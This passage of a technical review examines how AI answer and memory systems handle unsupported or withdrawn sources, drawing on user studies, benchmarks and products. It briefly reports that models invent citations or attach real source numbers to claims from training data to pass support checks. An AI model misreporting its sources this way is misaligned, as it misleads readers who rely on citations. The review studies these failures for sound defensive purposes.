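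Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the original, erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the rest, 45% gave the erroneous version (uncertainty range 31% to 60%). One question concerned a safety test for plastics that touch food. All five models answered that the test was optional, as in the original text, although the correction makes it mandatory. Only one of the 295 answers stated that the model did not know.

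A rate of 45% is close to what guessing between the two versions would produce, so it doesn't show that the models had memorised the errors. Gracia also tested whether a model trained on the legal collection favoured the erroneous wording more than the model it started from did. It did not, so the study doesn't show that the wrong answers came from that data. Claude made most of the study's judgments, with little human review, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool.

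Gracia's follow-up test gives the most useful result for regeneration. When the models saw both versions of a passage without labels, they picked the corrected one 53.4% of the time, and the larger models mostly chose whichever came second. When each version had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest in 65%. The labels made the task easy, but such a large gap makes clear that without them the models lacked information about which version applied.

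Removing a corrected source without a note may therefore be worse than replacing it. If S3's publisher has issued a corrected count, the fresh run should include the new version, its date, and a note that it replaces the old one. This shows the model which figure applies without repeating the wrong one. If the publisher has withdrawn S3 without replacing it, a short note that no reliable 2024 count is available might have a similar effect, though Gracia did not test that.

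If the new answer also gives 40,000, the figure still needs a source. A model may repeat the figure from memory and cite S4, which mentions traffic but not that number, so the answer must pass a support check before anyone accepts it.

### Which products offer regeneration

Vaquill, whose legal assistant deletes invented citation markers, used to regenerate answers automatically in an extra step. It dropped this step because it ran on nearly every complex query and slowed the answers for little gain. The company now regenerates an answer only if every citation in it is invented, which it takes as a sign that the model generated the answer from its training instead of its sources.

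When Vaquill has the model write an answer again, it tells the model how many real sources it has and asks it to cite only those and to state when a claim has no support. The new answer then goes through the same clean-up as any other. This keeps new invented citation markers from reaching the reader, but a model could still pass the check by attaching a real source's number to a claim from its training data.

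The rule limits the number of new attempts, but it misses some answers with invented citations. An answer with nine invented citations and one valid number would not trigger a new attempt. The bridge answer would not trigger one either, because S1, S2 and S4 are real. A threshold based on the share of unsupported claims would catch more of these cases but cause more frequent delays.

Glean, which makes an AI assistant for searching a company's documents, let users manually remove sources from an existing response until 2 December 2025. Glean (2025) said it removed the option to simplify the product and because newer models gave accurate answers without manual source selection. Users can now ask the assistant in ordinary language to exclude a source. One user objected that selecting sources and regenerating the response was quicker, and that people unfamiliar with writing prompts would find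 the new method confusing.

The old control also has a technical advantage. A button that removes a source can guarantee that the model never receives it, whereas a typed request works only if the system interprets it correctly. If Glean's assistant turns the request into a filter on a new search, the result may be close to a fresh run. If it only adds the request to the conversation, the problems that Ding and Park and colleagues found could arise. Glean doesn't explain which its assistant does.

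Other companies still provide such a control. Market Logic Software's *How to Manage Sources* describes one in a business research tool. Users untick the sources they don't want, add others from a list of further reading, and press a button to regenerate the answer. They can do this only once per question and must ask the question again to try a different selection. The regenerated answer has its own icon in the user's history, which shows later reviewers that the sources changed. Iris' *Exclude Specific Sources* describes a similar process for leaving out "unwanted or outdated" sources.

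Neither company says whether the model sees the old answer when it writes the new one. A buyer can test this by uploading a document with an invented figure that appears nowhere else, asking about the figure, and then regenerating the answer without the document. If the figure returns, it must have come from the old answer or from a copy of the document that the system failed to exclude, because the model cannot have learned it in training.

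## Telling the reader that support is missing

An editor who has found a claim without support can also leave it in the answer and tell the reader that support is missing, which is called *disclosure*. Disclosure changes less of the text than any other response, and the editor doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. But it relies on readers noticing the message and acting on it, and experiments suggest that they often don't.

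### Four ways to present the same claims

Suppose that, in the bridge example, the publisher has withdrawn S3. C2 (40,000 vehicles a day) then has no source, and C3 (traffic up 25% since 2019) has only S4, which gives the 2019 figure.

| Form | C2 | C3 | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | "It carries 40,000 vehicles a day" | "Traffic is up 25% since 2019 [S4]" | C2 never had a source, and C3 has one |
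| Status on the whole answer | Same words, under the heading "Unverified" | Same words, under the same heading | Something is wrong somewhere, perhaps with the opening year |
| Mark on the claim | "… a day [source removed]" | "… since 2019 [S4] [one source removed]" | C2 has lost its source, and C3 may or may not still stand |
| Note with the reason | "… a day [the publisher has withdrawn the count cited here]" | "… since 2019 [S4 gives only the 2019 figure; the publisher has withdrawn the 2024 count]" | Both figures are in doubt because of the same traffic count |

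Vaquill's legal assistant marks corrected answers "unverified" when it sends them by email or a connected channel, but it shows no such warning in its chat window. Someone who reads a corrected answer in chat could therefore miss a warning that a colleague gets with the same answer by email.

Vaquill's "unverified" status doesn't identify the sentence that changed. Any correction triggers it, so an answer that lost one bad marker out of ten gets the same label as one that lost all ten. The word is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody has checked the answer or that part of it failed a check. Vaquill uses it in the second sense, so the rest of the answer may be fine.

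The most useful form is a note that includes the reason support is missing, because the reason affects how much trust the claim still deserves. For C2, the notes might read as follows.

| Why S3 was removed | Possible note on C2 |
|---|---|
| It doesn't exist | "The source cited for this figure does not exist. No other source was found." |
| It is real but lacks the figure | "The source cited here does not give this figure." |
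| A rule forbids showing it | "A source that we cannot show you gives this figure." |
| Its publisher withdrew it | "The publisher has withdrawn the source cited for this figure." |
| The user deleted it | "You removed the source cited for this figure." |

These notes say "cited for" rather than "came from" because a citation doesn't establish where the model got a claim. The note about a forbidden source needs particular care, since even admitting that a confidential document exists may break the rule. C4 (89% of the design limit) also needs a note, such as "calculated from the 40,000 above, which has no source". A system can write that note only if it has identified that C4 depends on C2.

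### Whether a missing citation is warning enough

A designer might see no need to tell readers that a sentence has no citation, because they can see that for themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, each with a prepared response from a fictional AI. The responses varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included clickable sources, and each person saw all eight combinations. The table gives the share of people who submitted the same answer as the AI.

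| Response | With sources | Without sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right, bare answer | 73.4% | 67.2% |
| Right, with explanation | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| Wrong, bare answer | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 76.9% | 82.8% |

When answers came without sources, people followed the wrong ones more often and the right ones less often, which is the opposite of what a warning should achieve.

Participants noticed that something was missing. When a bare answer was right, their average confidence in their own final answer was 5.50 out of 7 with sources and 4.55 without. The share who would have asked a follow-up question was 34.4% with sources and 71.4% without. One participant called the lack of links "a red flag". Without links, participants had nothing to check, and several wrote that they had to rely on intuition. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered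 correctly in a pilot, so intuition often led to the AI's wrong answer.

This experiment differs from a clean-up step in two ways. Its sources were real and mostly relevant, so some of their benefit came from pages that contradicted the AI. Readers don't lose that benefit when a program deletes an invented source. The experiment's sources were also missing from the whole response, whereas C2 would be an uncited sentence among cited ones. Readers could notice the gap more easily, or they could assume that the nearby citations cover C2.

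Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured trust directly. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website that sent the questions to ChatGPT and showed up to three sentences of each reply. The researchers assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations were the top Google results for the answer for some participants, and random addresses from other people's questions for others. Participants could see an address by moving the mouse over its number, and they rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

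Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. By this measure, readers would trust an answer about as much after a clean-up step deleted four of its five citations. Deleting all five would lower average trust by less than half a point.

Ding and colleagues also report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random, leaving about 0.13. They don't report a test of that remaining gain, and individual ratings varied so much that it could easily be chance. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

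Participants looked at the addresses for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. They trusted those answers less, but people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so looking may not have lowered their trust. Answers whose random citations they had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, not detectably different from answers with no citations. Finding a random citation didn't lower people's trust in later answers.

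Studies of votes on real answers are larger but less controlled. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks on a public website where two anonymous AI models with web search answered the same question and the user could vote for the better answer. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same method with questions about scientific literature. They collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training.

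Both studies fitted a model in which each feature of an answer has a coefficient *β*. If two answers are otherwise equal and differ by one unit in that feature, the answer with more of it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*))

A coefficient of zero therefore means an even chance. The units are normalised within each study, so the comparison between studies is approximate.

| More of this in one answer | Search Arena: *β* | Chance of winning | SciArena: *β* | Chance of winning |
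|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) | 46% |

The public voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones, and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers favoured supporting citations and penalised bad ones. In both studies a language model judged whether citations supported their claims, and Miroyan and colleagues used it to check only about 800 conversations. The results are correlations, so the public voters may have favoured answers with irrelevant citations partly for some other reason.

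*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for answer length and content. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if the variety of its cited sources was one standard deviation greater than its rival's, and 3.5 points less likely to win if its total number of citations was one standard deviation higher. The researchers who voted therefore seem to prefer a few different sources to the same ones cited repeatedly.

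They also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection in which people who had or were studying for doctorates judged answers to research questions. Some of these answers had visible faults, such as a number in the text with no entry in the reference list. An answer with more such mismatches was 10.1 points less likely to win. The sample is small, but the result matters for clean-up steps because deleting an invented marker hides this fault. A reader who sees a marker for source 7 above a list of five sources has a reason to doubt the answer. If the marker is silently removed, the invented claim remains but the reader no longer sees that warning.

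Four language models that judged the same pairs did not penalize mismatches this strongly. Tuning an assistant on such models' judgments may therefore give it little reward for honest references.

Differences between the readers explain some of the apparent conflict between the studies. Experts who were asked to judge answers and could open the sources paid attention to whether the citations were good. The general public seems to respond more to whether there are citations at all. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations (2025)*, a qualitative study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, participants often verified answers that were important to their work or personal lives, but typically accepted everyday answers without checking. None of these studies tested how people respond to a single uncited sentence in an otherwise cited answer, so we can only guess how readers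 would treat C2.

### What helps readers judge a claim

A note's content matters as much as its presence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. They had an AI extract facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. They then replaced some of the facts with plausible errors so that about 30% were wrong. 162 people judged 15 facts each. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the fact, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

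| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong facts caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If exactly 30% of the facts are wrong and people catch a share *b* of them, then accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6*b* − 0.3. For the explanation group, this difference is −0.057, so *b* is about 41%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who accept nearly everything are right about nearly all the true facts. The difference in the share of errors caught was large and statistically significant.

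Irons and colleagues had told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, which put its explanations at a disadvantage, although it sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer anyway. A more neutral prompt might have done less harm, but the result still favours showing readers the evidence over showing them a model's justification of the claim. For C3, that would mean printing S4's sentence about 2019 traffic beside the claim, so that readers could see that the 2024 figure is missing.

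People given three paragraphs accepted too few facts, perhaps because they rejected those that the paragraphs didn't fully settle. For facts that combined several points, as claim C3 does, the group with the full article scored highest, although its lead over the paragraph group was not statistically significant.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested citations that lead to a calculation instead of a document. Their system links each figure in an answer to the steps that produced it. For example, readers can see that an online shop's 31.3% cart abandonment figure is the 67.3% of visitors who added an item minus the 36% who reached the checkout. A similar display could show the calculation behind C4's 89%.

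Two experiments each involved 90 people whose jobs included data analysis. In each experiment, three groups of 30 rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to +3. One group saw the statements with no support, one with computer code, and one with citations. All the statements in the first experiment were correct. In the second, four were wrong, and the citation display marked each wrong claim and the data that conflicted with it in red.

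| Average rating | No support | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Correct statements, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot, second experiment | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

People who saw no support rated the wrong statements as fairly accurate, slightly higher than the correct ones. One wrong statement presented the share of traffic from email for visitors of all ages as the share for visitors aged 45 to 70. Readers couldn't tell from the wording that it was wrong. They would probably assume that a bare C2 was accurate too.

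The red marks worked very well, but they combined a warning with the evidence for it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The marks were also always right, unlike any actual verifier. They identified errors, whereas a reader who sees a note that S3 is gone learns only that support is missing. Law and colleagues measured how accurate people thought the statements were, not what people then did with them.

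### What labels on unsupported claims do

No experiment on AI answers appears to have tested a label such as "source removed", or to have compared telling readers that a citation is gone with not telling them. The closest test used *PaperTrail*, which matches claims in an answer with claims in scholarly papers. It shows readers which of the answer's claims have no support in the papers and which of the papers' claims the answer omits. In the study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations.

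The 26 researchers in the study reported significantly lower trust in the AI after using PaperTrail. But they relied on its text about as much as before, judging by how many characters they changed, and their confidence in the edited version didn't change detectably. They liked the breakdown but found it cluttered the screen when they had little time. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in editing. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects a label to have the same effect as a correction, because these readers were experts who could see the warnings and whose task was to edit.

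A label can even discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)*, 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from an AI that displayed its uncertainty about the whole response, about each step of its reasoning, or about single words. The three displays had different effects:

- Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often.
- Marks on the whole response or on reasoning steps did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers.
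- Marks on reasoning steps also made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided.

An uncertain word is different from a claim without a source, so these results may not apply here. Marking single claims is otherwise the more precise choice, but the results suggest that readers may treat the marks as a complete check and stop checking for themselves.

That risk extends to claims without labels. If C2 is labelled "source removed" and C5 (the bridge is painted green) has no label, a reader may conclude that C5 passed a check, although it never had a source. None of these experiments measured whether unlabelled claims gain credibility beside labelled ones. A direct test would show two groups the same answer, with the label on C2 for only one group, and compare how much each group believes C5. Until someone runs that test, a system that labels removals could also label claims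 that never had a citation, or at least state what its labels cover.

The labels also depend on which verifier the system uses. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, two verifiers checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. MiniCheck found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and a language model found none for 11.0%. At those rates, an answer with 20 claims would carry about six warnings with MiniCheck and about two with the language model. Both verifiers flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%.

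A cautious designer could show a warning only when both verifiers reject a claim. Each warning would then be more credible, but some unsupported claims would get no warning. Warnings about the removal itself avoid much of this problem. For example, "We removed a citation to a page that does not exist" describes what the system did, so it remains true even if the claim is correct.

### Leaving the decision to the reader

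The best argument for disclosure is that it keeps true claims in the answer. Many claims that fail a support check are probably true, and deleting them all can remove much of the answer. Readers' needs also differ, and disclosure lets them decide whether to rely on a claim. An uncertain figure of 40,000 is good enough for a visitor who wonders whether the bridge is busy, but not for an engineer planning repairs.

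A note also alerts readers to the removal, so they have a chance to correct a mistake in the clean-up step. If a program deleted S3 because a website blocked its request, a reader who knows the traffic report can point out that it exists.

But disclosure leaves readers to check the claim from a single sentence, when the system can usually check it better because it has the sources, a search tool and a verifier. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. People who rarely open the links they are given will rarely search for the source of a traffic count that has no link. Participants who did click were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

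C3 shows the problem best, because a reader who sees the mark "one source removed" has to open S4 and work out that it can't support the claim alone. A verifier could check this before the answer appears. The system could then replace the vague mark with a specific note or omit the claim.

Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent. In the second experiment by Law and colleagues, people who saw the errors in red rated the chatbot's reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for those who saw only code, although the chatbot made equivalent errors for both groups. Public votes in Search Arena favoured answers with more citations, whether or not the citations were relevant. A company that judges its assistant by such ratings would get lower ratings for deleting bad citations, and possibly even lower ones for telling readers it had done so.

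Where the warning appears affects who sees it. A status at the top of an answer is lost when someone copies a single sentence into a report. The warning can instead be part of the sentence, as in "A count that its publisher has since withdrawn put traffic at 40,000 vehicles a day." This is longer than C2 with a label, but anyone who quotes the whole sentence also quotes the warning.

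## When the source is withdrawn after the answer was delivered

By the time a source is withdrawn, the reader may have saved the answer or pasted it into a report, and an AI agent may have stored the answer's conclusions for later tasks. Suppose the publisher withdraws S3, the traffic report in the bridge example, a month after a user received the answer. Deleting S3 from the system's library doesn't change any of these copies. They still contain C2 (40,000 vehicles a day), C3 (traffic up 25% since 2019) and C4 (89% of the design limit), and someone has to find them before anyone can correct them.

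### Saved chats

Adobe's *Review citations and source content* (2026), a help page for its AI Assistant, explains that users can deselect a collection of files the assistant draws on. The assistant then ignores that collection in future responses, but earlier responses stay in the saved chat with their citations.

Keeping an answer's citations after a user deselects a collection lets anyone who reopens the chat see which files the answer cited. Deselecting a collection doesn't imply that anything in it is wrong, and removing the citations would make a supported answer look unsupported.

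Adobe says the assistant will not use a deleted or inaccessible file for future responses, but it does not mention changing earlier answers that cited the file or notifying their readers. If someone deleted the file because its traffic count was wrong, the saved chat would still give the 40,000 figure with a citation. A reader might not notice a problem until they clicked the link and found it broken. If the publisher withdrew the report but the file stayed in the collection, the link would still work and the reader would have no sign of the withdrawal.

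A dated note beside the old answer would keep the record and warn the reader. It would be less effective in later replies in the same chat, because the model could still repeat the withdrawn figure.

### How one observation undermines a decision

Agents with long-term memory store facts and conclusions and reuse them in later sessions, often without rechecking the original source. *PACMI*, an October 2026 proposal for keeping such memories up to date, illustrates the problem with a hotel booking. An observation supports a memory about Hotel X, the memory supports a claim, and a decision uses the claim. The memory could be that the hotel has rooms on January 10, the claim that it suits the trip, and the decision to recommend it. Then the agent observes that Hotel X is sold out on that date.

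The system gives each stored item one of four states. The state raises or lowers the item's score when the agent searches its memory to answer a question about the present.

| State | Item in the hotel example | Meaning | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A similar memory that doesn't depend on the old one | Still usable | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | The claim | Depends on evidence that changed | +0.04 |
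| Historical only | The decision | Kept for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | The memory about Hotel X | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

The system deletes nothing, so the agent can still explain what it recommended and why.

It also avoids discarding memories that only resemble the outdated one. A language model compares the new evidence with each candidate memory and chooses one of six relations, such as "duplicate", "update" and "unrelated". Only an update or a contradiction changes a memory directly, and the change then spreads along recorded links. A note about a neighbouring hotel stays active even if it shares most of its words with the outdated memory, because it doesn't depend on that memory.

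The test had 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past, and one that assumed the outdated fact. *PACMI* answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best of five other methods. The whole difference came from the questions that assumed the outdated fact, where it scored 97% against 71%. A method that overwrote old values in memory answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, because those values were gone.

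These results are weaker evidence for tracing dependent claims than the totals suggest. Turning off the spread along links raised errors from 3 to 11 in 300, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model received up to five entries at a time, so it could usually work out the answer anyway. Most of the benefit came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. No method that marked memories as outdated marked an unaffected one by mistake, so the test also doesn't show that links protect similar memories better than a model's own judgment.

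### Which dependent claims actually change

The link-following rule flags every item it reaches, even one with other support. If S1 were withdrawn, the rule would flag the bridge's opening year (C1), although S2 also gives the year. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more lenient rule, which keeps a claim if at least one unaffected source supports it. But this rule doesn't check whether that source supports the whole claim. A plan that fixes a destination and a budget survives even if the remaining source supports only the destination. Similarly, the rule could keep C3 because S4 supports its 2019 half.

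Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how many of an AI assistant's stored conclusions were wrong after the facts behind them were corrected. Their simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them false, and stored conclusions based on these facts. The researchers corrected each false fact 20 steps after it arrived. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards, but keeping those in memory lowered the accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%.

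The system could find nearly all the wrong conclusions by following only some of the links. When a language model recorded only the facts that materially supported each conclusion, its links led to about half of the dependent conclusions in the longest chains, but 95–100% of the wrong ones. The same number of randomly chosen links led to only about two thirds of the wrong ones.

Chae and colleagues explain this with a *certificate*, a set of inputs that is enough to settle the conclusion, much like one of de Kleer's sets of assumptions. The system needs to record only one certificate for each conclusion. If it records S1 for C1, a change to S2 requires no work, and a change to S1 makes the system derive C1 again from all its sources. When the system followed only these links, it had to derive 44% to 57% fewer conclusions again, with almost no loss of accuracy.

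The recording model used about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per simulated run to save roughly 2,000 in repairs. In lookups where every step was essential, there was little work to save. The system also needs the full list of sources to rederive a conclusion, so a certificate can shorten the list of claims to recheck but can't replace the log.

### Marked as withdrawn but still in use

Marking a memory as withdrawn does not help if the search still returns it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that forbade it. Two configurations, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its default filter switched off, returned the old policy with its "revoked" status visible and ranked it above the new one in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because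 revoked policies tend to use more absolute wording, which the search ranks higher.

The agents received the text of the policies without their status, and took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text identified which policy was old. Filtering out revoked records before the agents read them lowered the rate to zero.

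The filter depends on a revocation mark, which systems often fail to create. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, three of the five systems never marked the old policy as revoked. A withdrawal notice should therefore go to the memory system as a change of status for a named source, not as another message for a model to interpret.

A system also cannot rely on agents to check the sources of memories they inherit. In Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent took over six one-line memories from earlier work and could open the source records for two of them before making a business decision. One memory was a warning that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be repeated. A later record withdrew that warning, and the agent would have seen the withdrawal by opening the memory's source.

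The decision followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). The models checked the warning's source in only about a fifth of runs. They checked that source in about two thirds of runs when the same memory contained no warning, perhaps because a firm prohibition seems settled. Reassigning one of the two checks to the warning's source raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. Ten other models gained 62 percentage points on average.

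That intervention relied on the experimenter's knowledge of which memory was outdated. A realistic alternative was a one-sentence instruction to prioritize memories that state a limit on a possible course of action. In a related test, this rule raised the share of correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points, whereas showing the date of each memory's latest source record barely changed what the agents checked. But the outdated memory in that test stated such a limit, so the rule might not lead an agent to check a plain figure like the 40,000. The system itself should therefore flag the memories affected by a withdrawal.

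### Noticing the change and repairing it

After a system detects that a stored item is out of date, it still has to produce a correct replacement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately in *MemShift*. They generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for invented people and had a model derive 48 facts about each person. Some facts were simple, such as an employer, while others applied the person's own definition, such as which contacts count as important.

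They then introduced five kinds of change: revising a source, deleting one, changing a definition, switching to another model, and moving the memory to another product. For the facts that should change, the share that is correct afterwards is

(1 − *m*) · *r* + *m* · *a*

where *m* is the share of changes that the memory misses, *r* is the share of re-derived facts that are right, and *a* is the share of the missed facts that are right anyway. The table gives this share for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, with exact recomputation by a program as an upper limit on repair.

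| | Source revised | Source deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not detected, model derives the facts | 62.8% | 9.0% |
| Changes detected, model derives the facts | 68.3% | 58.2% |
| Changes not detected, exact recomputation | 80.1% | 18.8% |
| Changes detected, exact recomputation | 93.1% | 73.1% |

Detecting a change helped most after a deletion, probably because the right response was often to stop giving the fact. It helped little when the model then had to calculate a new value. After a change of definition, the memory that detected the change gave 6.7% of the redefined facts correctly, and the one that missed it gave 7.5%. Four open models re-derived at most 25% of the changed definition-based facts correctly, compared with at least 91% for exact recomputation. The calculation behind C4 is much simpler, but storing the formula and having a program rerun it is still safer.

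The detection in the table was crude, since it re-derived nearly every fact at every checkpoint. A more selective version monitored only the records the model had cited. This clearly helped after deletions, because the deleted record was usually the cited one. But it missed 16.9% of the changed facts after source revisions, mostly because new records had become relevant since the model wrote its citations. A citation log is therefore a good way to find answers affected by a withdrawal, but it is unreliable for finding those that a newer traffic report has made outdated.

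### Why summaries are the hard case

Summaries can break the links that all these methods need. Suppose an agent condenses the bridge answer, a news article and a user's remark into the sentence "The bridge is busy and getting close to its limit". If the agent didn't record the sources, searching for S3 or "40,000" won't find the sentence. A list of sources for the whole summary would help find it, but wouldn't show which sentences depended on S3.

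*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with persistent memory. It found that summarising can drop the source references that a later audit needs, and that deletion usually changes one stored version of a fact but leaves copies derived from it. It classified 269 works as dealing with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and only 27 as offering any way to reverse its effects. The review isn't exhaustive, but the imbalance is large.

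Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) show in *AfterDeleteBench* that a deleted fact can survive in a summary. They gave a memory system a message containing an invented secret code, had it build a summary, and then deleted the message. A single question recovered the code in 68% of cases on one set of examples and 64% on another. The code never appeared when the system had not seen the message. The summary was just the text of the stored records joined together, so the experiment doesn't show how often a condensed summary would keep such a detail.

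Their other test is more worrying. Three models reconstructed a code in 62% to 99% of cases, even though memory held only its three parts and the rule for combining them. The bridge answer has the same weakness. If an editor deletes C2 but leaves C3, anyone can multiply S4's 32,000 by 1.25 and recover the 40,000.

Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery of the deleted message to zero by discarding every summary whose recorded sources included it and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining sources. This worked because their system had a complete record of sources. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes doing the same for summaries of conversations. It also recommends using summaries selectively when writing new replies, because any reply written with a summary may depend on every message used to make that summary.

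Without such a record, nobody can reliably list the affected claims. The safest course is to withdraw the whole summary and rebuild it from the surviving originals. If the originals no longer exist, a verifier can test each sentence against whatever sources remain, but it will also reject sentences whose only problem is a missing source.

### Withholding everything until it passes a check

Rebuilding takes time, and agents may use outdated items in the meantime. The survey by Ding and colleagues singles out a "barrier-first" method as the strongest result on deleting derived information. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe how it works:

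1. When a source changes, the system follows the recorded links and takes every item derived from that source out of use.
2. It decides whether to remove each item, recalculate it with a program, or have a model write it again from the remaining sources.
3. It chooses which items are worth the cost of rebuilding. If one item needs another, it rebuilds the other first.
4. It tests each new version and returns only those that pass.

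Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use after a change. The barrier-first method left none, but its design guarantees this if the links are complete. Its repair rates are more informative. After a correction, it rebuilt 45.1% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 33.1% on another. After a deletion, it rebuilt 22.4% and 5.1%. Attempting every possible repair restored barely more, so the limit on repairs wasn't the main obstacle. When a source disappears without a replacement, most of what depended on it may have to stay out of use.

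The method is very sensitive to gaps in the record, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and this rose to 61.8% when they removed 5%. A final test that checked only the format accepted 88.6% of the faulty replacements.

The barrier also withholds many items that are still correct. In the supply-chain experiment, about three quarters of the dependent conclusions needed no change. An item that combined C1 and C2 would be unavailable during the repair, even though the opening year was never in doubt.

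### What to log, search for and report

A system that keeps no links between claims and their sources has to work them out after the withdrawal, which current models do badly. *RECON* (2026) tests this with 1,604 questions about conclusions and the evidence behind them, some of which later becomes invalid. The best system that wasn't given a graph of the links answered 22.4% correctly, and a system that was given one answered 54.6%. Even when the links are available, a program, not a language model, should follow them.

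The log should therefore begin when the model writes the answer.

| What to log | Bridge example | Use after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Each source's identifier, version and date | S3, first edition | Separates the faulty version from a corrected one at the same address |
| The sources, earlier claims and formula behind each claim | C4 is C2 divided by the limit in S4 | Finds C4, which has no citation |
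| Everything made from the answer | Chat title, summary, memory entry | Finds copies that no longer cite S3 |
| Where the answer went | Saved chat, two colleagues, another agent | Shows whom to notify |

The log itself can preserve information that a user wants erased. Ding and colleagues point out in their survey that a record nobody can alter is ideal for audits but makes deletion impossible. Storing identifiers and links instead of the text reduces this conflict, though even a document's name can reveal something confidential.

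When the publisher withdraws S3, the system or its operator can work through these steps:

1. Record the date and the reason, and whether a corrected version exists.
2. Block S3 and every stored item linked to it, so that searches no longer return them.
3. Look for copies of S3 at other addresses and for sources that took their figures from it, such as a newspaper article.
4. Search saved answers, summaries and memories for "40,000", "25%" and "89%", and for statements in words, such as "traffic is rising". This finds copies missing from the log, along with unrelated matches that a person has to sort out.
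5. Test each affected claim against the remaining sources, then repair, remove or label it.
6. Recalculate any figures with a program, and release only the items that pass.

The reason for the withdrawal determines who needs to hear about it. If the traffic count was wrong, everyone who received C2, C3 or C4 should get a notice, but people who received only the opening year don't need one. The notice should quote the affected claims as well as name S3, because someone who copied only the 89% may never have seen the source. If a licence expired, recipients need to be told only if they must delete their copies. If a user deleted private information, the notice must not repeat it.

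Users may not know what an agent has stored. Ding and colleagues' survey cites an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation. A notice to the user should therefore list the affected memories as well as the affected answers.

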